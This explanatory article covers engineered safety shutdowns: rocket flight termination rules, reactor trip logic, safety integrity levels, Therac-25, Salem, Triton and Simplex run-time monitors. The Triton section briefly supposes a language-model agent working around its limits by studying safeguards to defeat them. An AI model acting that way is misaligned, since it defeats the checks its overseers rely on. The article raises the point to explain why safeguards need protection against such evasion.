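In January 2025 SpaceX lost contact with another upper stage more than eight minutes after launch. The stage broke up about three minutes later, and the company concluded that the safety system had triggered by itself, as designed. A ground officer would have had no data to act on. Debris still fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, where it reportedly damaged a car, and air traffic controllers had to hold or divert aircraft. Terminating a flight limits where debris lands, but the area beneath still has to be clear.

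Autonomous units also make false trips. In March 2024 the onboard system destroyed the Japanese company Space One's first Kairos rocket about five seconds after liftoff. The company found that the first stage had produced slightly less thrust than predicted, so the rocket's speed fell below the permitted range. The unit had applied its rule correctly, but the limit was too tight for the real rocket, much like the acceleration limit that aborted NEAR's engine burn.

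### How much risk US law allows

The FAA's Part 417 rules required a highly reliable termination system on every guided expendable rocket. The newer Part 450 replaces several sections of detailed instructions with required results, and no longer requires a termination system for every mission (Larson, Ricketson and Wilde, 2021, *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*). Both sets of rules applied for five years. The FAA removed Part 417 from the federal code on 10 March 2026, and all licensing now comes under Part 450 (FAA, *Legacy Regulations*).

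An operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is no more than 0.0001, or one in 10,000 launches. A casualty here means a death or a serious injury. The expected number is a sum over all the ways in which the flight could hurt people:

expected casualties = sum of (probability of each outcome × casualties if it happens)

The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million per launch, and the same limit applies to the chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft. The limit is somewhat higher for people working at neighbouring launch sites.

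These limits apply to each launch, so the total permitted risk grows with the number of launches. CNA's *US proposes space launch rule changes in potential boost for SpaceX* reports 178 launches in 2025 and a White House goal of at least 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. If there were 1,000 launches a year and each reached the collective limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average.

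An average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in 100,000 and would injure five people. It adds only 0.00005 to the expected casualties, half the permitted amount. Part 450 therefore has a second measure, conditional expected casualties, which is the number expected if the failure does happen. Here it is five. This measure determines how good a termination system has to be:

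| Conditional expected casualties in the worst foreseeable failure | Requirement under Part 450 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | no flight abort needed on this ground |
| between 0.001 and 0.01 | if the operator relies on flight abort, a system that meets the general design and testing rules for safety-critical equipment |
| more than 0.01 | if the operator relies on flight abort, a system with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence |

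Above 0.001, an operator can avoid using flight abort by convincing the FAA that the vehicle itself is reliable enough. An operator may also need flight abort to meet the ordinary limits on collective and individual risk. For comparison, FAA (2024) gives an average of 0.01 deaths on the ground per crash of a light or private aircraft.

A reliability of 0.999 means the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The confidence level describes the strength of the evidence for that figure. Reaching it by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The requirement applies separately to the onboard equipment and any ground equipment. If a command needs both and they fail independently, the chance that it works is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. Putting the whole system on board removes the factor for ground equipment.

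Even so, the figure depends on whether success means that the detonators fire on command or that the vehicle breaks up within the time the flight safety limits allow. Starship's system met only the first standard in April 2023.

On 5 November 2026 the FAA proposed further changes, with public comment open until 9 December, according to the law-firm summary *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026). One proposal would clarify when an operator must end a flight. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* describes another that would set conditions for switching off the abort system during some phases of a mission and switching it on again later. The current rules already let operators stop using the abort system for the rest of a flight once it would no longer materially reduce the risk of a serious accident. Switching it back on in flight is harder because the operator has to be sure it is working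 again before the next dangerous phase begins.

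## Interlocks and independent shutdown systems

A flight termination system acts after a rocket has gone off course. An interlock acts earlier, by making a dangerous action physically or logically impossible until stated conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven cannot heat while its door is open, because opening the door breaks the heating circuit. A shutdown system stops a process that is already running, for example by closing the feed valve to an overheating vessel in a chemical plant.

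An interlock that prevents a dangerous process from starting does not have to act within the time to harm, as a shutdown system must. But it only protects against conditions that designers can specify in advance and a sensor can check. A broken door switch can also keep a working machine from starting, which is the equivalent of a false trip.

Some devices do both jobs. The gate switch that stops a robot arm also prevents it from starting while the gate is open.

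### How a reactor trips

In a pressurised-water reactor, electrically powered mechanisms hold control rods above the core. The rods absorb neutrons, so dropping them into the core stops the chain reaction. Engineers call this a reactor trip or scram. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this process from the sensors to the rods in one common design.

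In a trip on high pressure, for example, four sensors measure the pressure of the cooling water, each with its own power supply and cable route. An electronic switch in each channel compares the reading with a limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch, about 160 times atmospheric pressure. Below the limit, the switch sends current to a relay in each of two separate logic cabinets. At the limit, it cuts that current, and the relays open their contacts.

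When two of the four channels have done this, each cabinet cuts the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed. The breaker opens, the rods lose power, and gravity pulls them into the core. The two breakers are in series in the supply line, so opening either one drops the rods.

Each step from the sensor to the rods happens because a current stops. A cut wire or a blown fuse therefore has the same effect as a dangerous reading, and a total loss of power shuts the reactor down. By contrast, the logic has to energise relays to start the emergency cooling equipment, whose pumps also need electricity. The core keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after the rods have dropped, so a loss of power can still endanger the plant even though it shuts the reactor down.

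The ordinary control system shares some sensors with the protection system, which could have let a fault in one spread to the other. Isolation amplifiers pass the signals in one direction only, so a short circuit on the control side does not reach the protection side.

NRC also reports that the estimated risk of core damage would be about 1,300 times higher at the Surry plant and 450 times higher at Sequoyah if the trip system were certain to fail.

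### Voting between channels

As with a spacecraft's sensors, requiring two channels to agree reduces false trips but makes missed trips more likely. Larger groups of channels can reduce both errors at once.

Suppose each channel misses a real danger one time in 100, and at any moment has a one in 100 chance of wrongly signalling danger. If the channels fail independently, the results are:

| Channels that must agree | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false trip at a given moment |
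|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 2 | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 of 4 | about 1 in 250,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |

With two-out-of-four voting, a missed trip requires at least three channels to fail. If p is the chance that one channel fails, the chance of a missed trip is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 0.000004 when p is 0.01. This chance is much higher if one cause, such as a calibration error, can disable three channels together. Two wrong signals cause a false trip, which is more likely than under two-out-of-three voting because there are more channels.

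Voting also lets technicians test the system while the reactor runs. They put one channel into its tripped state, which turns two-out-of-four voting into one-out-of-three. Until the test ends, one false signal from any of the other three channels would shut the reactor down. In the example, the chance of that rises to about one in 34.

A few trips used at low power need a signal from only one of two channels. Putting either channel into its tripped state would shut the reactor down at once, so technicians bypass the channel instead, leaving only the other one to trigger the trip.

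To test a trip breaker, technicians close a bypass breaker that carries the current around it. Bypassing both trip breakers would seriously weaken the protection, so an interlock prevents it. If someone tries to close the second bypass breaker while the first is closed, the interlock opens both bypass breakers.

### How reliable a shutdown has to be

A chemical plant may have dozens of protective functions, such as closing a valve when a tank is too full, and the owner has to decide how reliable each one must be. *SIS Design Basis Report Methodology* (2026), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, sets out the usual steps. Engineers define the hazard, estimate how severe and how likely the accident is, and compare the resulting risk with what the company tolerates. The gap between the two determines how much the function has to reduce the risk.

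IEC 61508 groups the answers into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives these bands for functions that act only on demand:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
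| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Consider a fuel tank whose level control fails once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, and lets the tank overflow. Suppose one overflow in ten ignites, and someone is close enough to die in a quarter of those fires. The rate of fatal accidents without further protection is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years

If the company tolerates one such accident in 100,000 years, the function that shuts off the flow may fail with a probability of at most:

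0.00001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.002

That is a risk reduction of 500 times, which falls within SIL 2.

The result depends heavily on the estimates. If three overflows in ten ignited, the required probability would be about 0.0007, which is SIL 3. If the company instead counted on an operator to respond to an alarm nine times in ten, the requirement would loosen to 0.02, which is only SIL 1. Counting on the operator would be dangerous in a plant like the xylene unit that Akintoye and Harrow simulated, where operators did not have enough time to respond.

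Hidden faults determine whether the equipment meets its target. A valve that has stuck open looks normal until someone needs it to close, so plants test such equipment at regular intervals. For a single channel whose faults stay hidden until the next test, a common approximation is:

average probability of failure on demand = rate of hidden dangerous faults × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault is equally likely to appear early or late in the interval. If the shut-off function in the example develops such faults at a rate of 0.01 a year, yearly tests give an average of 0.005. This is within SIL 2 but 2.5 times the limit for the tank. To meet that limit, the plant would need to test at least every 0.4 years, or roughly every five months. Each SIL covers a tenfold range, so the label alone does not show that a function is good enough.

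This calculation covers only random hardware failures. A programming error is present from the first day, and repeating the same test every five months may never reveal it. According to the IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, safety integrity covers both these random failures and systematic ones, such as those in software. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how engineers develop and check a safety function.

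HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, advises plants to use different technologies for their safeguards, supply them with separate power and other utilities, and maintain and test them independently, so that one cause does not disable them all. It also recommends simple technical solutions over complex ones.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

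The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment. If the strong beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose. AECL relied on software to prevent this.

At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, two patients died after a software error in the Therac-25 that appeared only when an operator edited the treatment settings within a short period. The older Therac-20 contained the same error, but Leveson and Turner note that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. This is unusually direct evidence for the interlocks, because both machines had the same error and only the one without them killed patients.

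The Therac-25 also failed to measure the overdoses because the intense beam saturated its radiation detectors, which then indicated a low dose. A separate sensor gives little protection if it stops working under the conditions it is meant to detect.

AECL initially blamed an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty microswitch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. After changing the switch arrangement, the company claimed to have improved safety by a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner find this hard to justify because analyses of this kind left out the software, and a calculation that omits the most likely cause of failure underestimates the risk.

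In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective. According to an internal memo, the agency's reviewers could not find every way the software might fail. The FDA therefore required AECL to add a hardware interlock to confirm the turntable's position before the beam could start. In case the interlock failed, AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation.

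Leveson and Turner blame the accidents only partly on missing interlocks. They also criticise AECL for investigating early reports poorly and for not having the software independently checked. They advise keeping standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and never making software solely responsible for safety. Writing 30 years after the accidents, Leveson reports in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware backups and often controls those that remain.

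### Salem: two breakers that did not open

The Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey has a Westinghouse trip system with two breakers. On 22 February 1983, during startup at 20% power, low water in a steam generator produced a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. According to a later NRC risk analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, operators had seen the water level falling rapidly and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds after the automatic trip failed.

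Because the manual trip worked, the plant's staff did not realise that the automatic one had failed. Control-room indications and computer data showed the failure, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, but the staff missed it and restarted the reactor. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and this time 25 seconds passed before operators tripped the reactor. Neither event damaged the plant. The NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then.

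During the trip, the coils lost their current as intended, but the latches they were supposed to release had jammed. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The system was designed to shut down on a loss of power, so a broken wire would trigger a shutdown, but a jammed latch could still prevent one.

Pressing the manual trip button also sent current to a second device in each breaker, the shunt trip coil, which opened the breaker by a different mechanism. The shunt coil needs power to act, while the ordinary coil acts when power is lost, so the two have different weaknesses. The plant already had shunt coils, but its automatic system did not use them.

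One of the two trip trains at the neighbouring Salem 2 had already failed during a reactor trip on 6 January, according to NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*. The NRC had also warned plants about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. Each single-breaker failure looked less serious than it was because the other breaker could still shut the reactor down.

The NRC later estimated the combined chance that the two Salem events would have led to core damage at 0.0046, or about one in 220. This estimate was probably too high, because the model did not fully account for the reactor's low power.

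In July 1983 the NRC required plants with Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make the automatic trip signal operate the shunt coil as well. It also told operators to find out why a reactor had shut down unexpectedly before restarting it, and to test the different trip mechanisms separately.

A federal rule on failures to trip followed in June 1984. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* requires a second shutdown system at pressurised-water reactors built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox. This system must use different equipment from the main one between the sensor output and the point where it cuts power to the rods. Westinghouse plants such as Salem do not need a second shutdown system. All pressurised-water reactors, including Westinghouse's, need separate equipment that stops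 the turbine and starts a backup water supply if the rods fail to drop. This equipment limits the damage but does not stop the chain reaction.

The argument over this rule began before Salem. Regulators raised concerns about failed trips in the mid-1960s, and the industry resisted new requirements. NRC staff estimated about two failures with potentially serious consequences per 10,000 reactor-years, while their target was one per million. They considered a second shutdown system but found no fully acceptable design.

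The evidence on the rule's effect is encouraging but limited. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, published in 2003, found no total failure of a trip system since 1984 and concluded that the rule had reduced the risk. Automatic trips had also fallen from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 since 1997, which alone cut the expected number of failed trips by a factor of eight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* argues that the rule came too late, after other changes had already reduced the hazard. The drop in automatic trips gives that criticism some support, although the NRC had recommended reducing them when it issued the rule.

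The NRC's estimates of the chance that a trip system fails on demand range from 0.0000018 to 0.000057. If each reactor has 0.5 demands a year, that is one failed trip every 35,000 to 1.1 million reactor-years, approximately. Fewer demands make reactors safer, but they also make it slower to gather evidence that the trip system works. The NRC expected that narrowing the range would take many more years of operation.

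### Triton: an intruder in the safety system

In 2017, intruders gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malicious software, later named Triton. These controllers were separate from the ones that ran the plant and were designed to shut it down if conditions became dangerous. The intruders' activity caused a fault that made the controllers shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt, and the investigation that followed uncovered the software.

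The shutdown was fortunate and does not show that the controllers could resist an attack. Their designers had prepared for worn parts, electrical faults and programming mistakes. An intruder, or a language-model agent that works around its limits, can study those precautions and look for a way past them. For example, voting among several processors protects against a fault in one of them, but gives little protection if someone loads the same altered program into all of them.

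The arithmetic behind safety integrity levels assumes that the dangerous condition and the safeguard's failure are independent. That assumption does not hold against an opponent who can disable the shutdown function and then create the dangerous condition.

Plants therefore need security measures in addition to reliable safety equipment. They can keep safety controllers off the networks that staff use for other work, and fit a physical key switch that blocks changes to the controllers' programs. The switch is itself an interlock, and it protects the programs only while the key is in the locked position.

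## Monitors that hand control to a simpler backup

A monitor can hand control to a second, simpler controller that keeps the machine running safely but less efficiently, rather than shutting it down as a reactor's trip system does. This widely used form of run-time assurance suits machines that cannot stop, such as an aircraft in flight, and those that can stop safely but may be expensive to stop.

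### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could change control software while the system was running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) point out in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* that computers should make such changes easy. The changes also have to be safe, so if the new program contains an error, a program that engineers already trust can take over.

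A Simplex system has three parts:

- The main controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it, which would mean showing by proof or thorough analysis that it always meets its safety requirements. It may be a complicated optimising program, a neural network or a human pilot.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify and does only what is needed to keep the machine safe.
- The monitor reads the machine's state at regular intervals and determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

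Sha (2001) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and questions the common belief that diverse versions of a program make a system robust. A team with a fixed budget can check one short program far more thoroughly than several long ones. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, states the aim more generally as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

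Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast, complicated program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and no item is missing. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list again.

Moving machines are harder to protect because nobody can take back a command after the machine has moved. The same command to accelerate may also be harmless on an empty road and fatal near a wall. The monitor therefore checks whether the backup could still recover from any state the command might leave the machine in. In what Sha calls forward recovery, the backup brings the machine to a new safe state, whereas a computer might restore an earlier state from a saved copy.

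Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the proof of safety, because the proof makes no assumption about how that controller works.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set is the safe envelope for a particular backup. It contains every state from which that backup, if it took over immediately, would keep the machine within its limits from then on. A car whose backup can steer as well as brake has a larger recoverable set than one whose backup can only brake.

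In symbols, if S is the recoverable set and x(t) is the machine's state at time t, then with the backup in control:

if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every later time t

Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant. The main controller may do anything it likes inside S, provided it never takes the machine outside.

The monitor has to switch before the machine reaches the edge of S, because it reads the state only at intervals and cannot stop the main controller from pushing the machine outwards between readings. It should therefore leave the main controller in charge only if every state the machine could reach before the next reading also lies in S.

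### A braking example

Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second towards a fixed obstacle. The monitor checks the distance every 0.2 seconds. If the main controller is faulty, the worst it can do is accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

In the worst case, the main controller starts to accelerate just after a check.

1. The car travels (10 × 0.2) + (½ × 3 × 0.2²) = 2.06 metres before the next check.
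2. By then its speed is 10 + (3 × 0.2) = 10.6 metres per second.
3. From that speed the backup needs 10.6² ÷ (2 × 5) = 11.24 metres to stop.
4. The total is 2.06 + 11.24 = 13.30 metres.

The backup must therefore take over at any check that finds the obstacle 13.3 metres away or less. For speed v, interval τ, worst acceleration a and braking b, the general formula is:

switching distance = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² ÷ 2b

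A designer who forgot the interval between checks would calculate only the braking distance from 10 metres per second, which is 10 metres. If a check found the obstacle just over 10 metres away, the monitor would do nothing. At the next check the car would be about 8 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10.6 metres per second. Even if it started braking then, it would hit the obstacle at 5.7 metres per second.

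More frequent checks let the main controller keep control for longer:

| Time between checks | Switching distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| continuous | 10.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 11.6 m |
| 0.2 s | 13.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 18.6 m |

In a real system, the switching distance must also allow for sensor error and braking delay. If the distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, and the car keeps moving at 10.6 metres per second for 0.1 seconds before the brakes take effect, the switching distance rises to about 14.9 metres.

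Designers can overlook such conditions until they attempt a formal proof. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues studied a drone that follows another and brakes if it gets too close. While working on the proof, they found that they could prove the design safe only if the interval between checks was no longer than the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

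### An ellipsoid that the backup never leaves

For the car, two numbers and a formula for stopping distance describe the recoverable set. An aircraft has many quantities that affect one another, such as pitch, speed and rate of turn. Engineers often handle these with a Lyapunov function, a single number V that measures how far the machine is from its target state and does not rise while the backup is in control. A common form is:

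V(x) = xᵀPx

Here x is the list of quantities, each measured from its target value, and xᵀ is the same list written as a row. P is a table of weights, chosen so that V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The states where V(x) is at most some constant c form an ellipsoid, or an ellipse if there are only two quantities.

If V never rises under the backup, a machine that starts inside the ellipsoid stays there, because leaving would require V to rise. Engineers choose c so that the whole ellipsoid lies within the machine's limits. The monitor then only has to calculate V and switch to the backup somewhat before V reaches c.

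An example from Hobbs and colleagues is equivalent to a cart on a short track. Its position p and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1, and the backup applies an acceleration of −p − v. The Lyapunov function is:

V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v²

With the backup in control, V changes at the rate −0.2p² − 2v², so it never increases. The ellipse V ≤ 1 extends to about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in speed, so it fits within the limits. The motor must be able to supply an acceleration of about 1.3, the most that the backup commands inside the ellipse.

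At p = 0.5 and v = 0.5, V is 0.625 and the main controller may continue. At p = 0.9 and v = 0.9, both are still within their limits, but V is about 2.03. The cart is moving outwards too fast for the backup to stop it before p passes 1.

If V falls slowly, the machine stays safe but may remain near the edge for a long time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) therefore requires V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction in every control cycle, so that the backup meets a recovery deadline. If the fraction is 10%, V drops below a tenth of its starting value within 22 cycles. The method also looks for the largest region in which the backup can keep the machine safe.

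### Simulating the backup during operation

Calculating a good recoverable set in advance can be impractical for a complicated machine. The monitor can instead repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state while the machine runs. It checks that the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain. For example, a car can park, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can settle into an orbit that avoids its neighbours.

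This method copes better with changing surroundings because when an obstacle moves, engineers only have to update the simulation. But it needs more computing power in operation, and its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. The simulation also checks the path only at separate points, so the machine could in principle break a limit between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider this risk acceptable for most practical purposes and suggest closer spacing or an extra margin where it is not.

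### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex monitor passes on either the main controller's command or the backup's. If the backup can only brake fully, passengers feel a jolt even when slowing slightly would have been enough. A safety filter instead changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

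rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α is positive. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it must not fall. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the main controller's request.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a wall and its speed follows commands immediately. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 2, and let α be 0.5 per second. Since h falls at the robot's approach speed, that speed may not exceed 0.5 × h. At 12 metres from the wall, the limit is 5 metres per second, so the filter leaves a request for 4 unchanged. At 6 metres, the limit is 2, so the filter cuts the same request to 2.

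The filter in this example starts to slow the robot 10 metres from the wall. A Simplex monitor with the car's timing and brakes would not intervene until about 5 metres from the wall, and would then brake as hard as possible. The filter slows the robot more gently, though a larger α would make it act later and more sharply.

Filters need an accurate model of how each command changes the machine's state, and their designers must show that at least one allowed command will always exist. Filters also usually have to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. A small aircraft computer may not have the capacity for this, which is one reason to prefer a fixed backup.

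### Handing control back

Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the main controller. If it does so as soon as the switching condition clears, the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

This could happen to the car in the braking example. After 0.2 seconds of braking, it has slowed to 9 metres per second and is 11.4 metres from the obstacle. The switching distance at that speed is 11.1 metres, so the monitor would release the brakes. If the main controller then held its speed or accelerated, the backup would have to brake again at the next check. The car would remain safe, but the repeated switching would be unpleasant for passengers and wear out the brakes.

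Designers can prevent this by making the condition for returning control to the main controller stricter than the condition for taking it away. They can also latch the switch, so that the backup keeps control until it finishes a set manoeuvre, reaches a particular state or receives permission from a person.

Slagel and colleagues give the example of a drone that meets another aircraft head-on. The backup moves the drone sideways while it continues forward, and returns control to the main controller only when the other aircraft is a set distance behind. Their proof rules require that whenever the condition for returning control is met, the condition for leaving the main controller in charge is met too. Otherwise the monitor would immediately take control away again.

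Whether to hand control back depends partly on why the backup took over. A gust of wind can push a machine with a sound controller towards the edge of its safe region, but a controller with a programming error will probably take it there again. Abate, Feron and Coogan show in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that the system stays safe even if a faulty controller gets control back, as long as the backup first returns the machine to the region where it can guarantee safety. The machine may still get very little useful work done.

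### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014. The pilot is the main controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre in which the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. Engineers could test this manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training.

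According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions with the ground third. To do no harm, the system must stay off during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. To avoid interfering, it must not act during a landing, and the pilot can switch it off.

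This ranking accepts some missed trips to prevent false ones, because an unexpected 5g pull by a fighter beside a tanker aircraft could itself cause a fatal accident. The order of priorities was critical to getting the system accepted. Range safety makes the opposite choice, because a stray rocket can kill people, while destroying one needlessly costs money.

During flight, the system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup recovery began at that moment, using navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a digital terrain map. It starts the recovery when this path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain.

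To decide how late the recovery could start, engineers needed to know when a pilot would act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated the timing. The engineers defined "time available" as how long a recovery could be delayed before it would scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an F-16 covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

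In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the pilot woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

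Published counts of the pilots and aircraft saved differ slightly. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch as saying the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin gives the same totals for 12 separate incidents since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which is probably an earlier count.

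These figures come from the system's maker and developers, but the successes are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would very probably have died. The failure rate can't be calculated from successes alone, since it also depends on how many F-16s hit the ground with the system fitted and working.

Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about one in 560, with 95% confidence. The Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of collisions in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, and says that such collisions account for 75% of F-16 deaths.

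Taiwan's air force has been waiting for a version of the ground collision avoidance system that works with its F-16s' older, partly analogue flight controls. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea that January. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of the system, saying that it takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

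### When the monitor is too cautious

A monitor that takes over too early wastes the main controller's abilities, and this can happen even when every calculation is correct. At p = 0.9 and v = −0.9, the cart is near one end of the track but moving back towards the middle, and the backup could easily keep it within its limits. However, V is about 1.70, which is outside the ellipse, so a monitor that relied on the ellipse would take over unnecessarily. This happens because the ellipse, although a safe set, is smaller than the real recoverable set.

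Backups commonly take control more often than they need to. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to verification methods that overestimate where the machine might go. These errors accumulate, so the region the methods can prove safe is too small.

If a person is the main controller, too many false trips can lead them to switch the monitor off. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do this. According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, NASA's project manager said fighter pilots had once resisted the technology.

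The designers of Auto GCAS responded by having the system act as late as possible and letting pilots choose between two levels of protection. The normal setting has buffers large enough for most flying. The other has smaller buffers for flying very low, which protect the pilot less but avoid needless recoveries. Pilots also trusted the system more because they could turn it off. An off switch makes sense for a pilot who wants to survive, but if a faulty controller could operate it, the controller could disable the protection against its own errors.

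Software can also enlarge the proven region during operation. In the method of Maderbacher and colleagues, the backup takes over whenever the main controller is about to leave that region. The software then analyses whether the backup would have been safe from the state the machine was about to enter. If so, it adds that state and the states the backup would pass through from there to the region, and the monitor no longer intervenes in them. If not, it searches for a short series of commands that would bring the machine back and adds them to the backup as a patch.

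Abate and colleagues instead let the main controller leave the protected region if its plan is first shown to lead back. The controller submits its planned commands, and the monitor calculates everywhere the machine could end up, allowing for disturbances. If the plan always leads back, the monitor stores it and lets the machine proceed. If a later plan fails this check, the monitor carries out the stored plan and then switches to the backup.

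All these methods let the machine operate closer to the true limit of safe operation, so they depend more heavily on an accurate model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may fail after physical damage, because the backup was designed for the undamaged machine. In the braking example, if worn brakes slow the car at 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, the correct switching distance rises from 13.3 metres to 20.8. A monitor still set to 13.3 metres could let the car hit the obstacle at 6.7 metres per second. Setting it to 20.8 metres from the start would prevent that, but in traffic with gaps of 15 metres the backup would take over at every check, even with good brakes.

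## When two safeguards are independent

A car's main controller and its backup rely on the same brakes, so worn brakes weaken both. Multiplying failure rates together, as the table on voting between reactor channels did, gives the right answer only if the safeguards are independent, and a common-cause failure like this one means they are not.

Two safeguards, A and B, are independent if the failure of one tells an engineer nothing about whether the other will fail. In symbols:

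P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails)

The left side is the chance that B fails on the occasions when A has failed. The right side is B's failure rate over all occasions. The chance that both fail is always:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

The second factor equals B's ordinary failure rate when the safeguards are independent. Otherwise it may be far higher, and tests of B alone will not reveal this.

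### What a small shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose two shutdown channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000 demands. The other failures coincide less than once in a million demands, so they barely affect the total.

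| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 5% | 20,000 demands |
| 10% | 10,000 demands |
| all | 1,000 demands |

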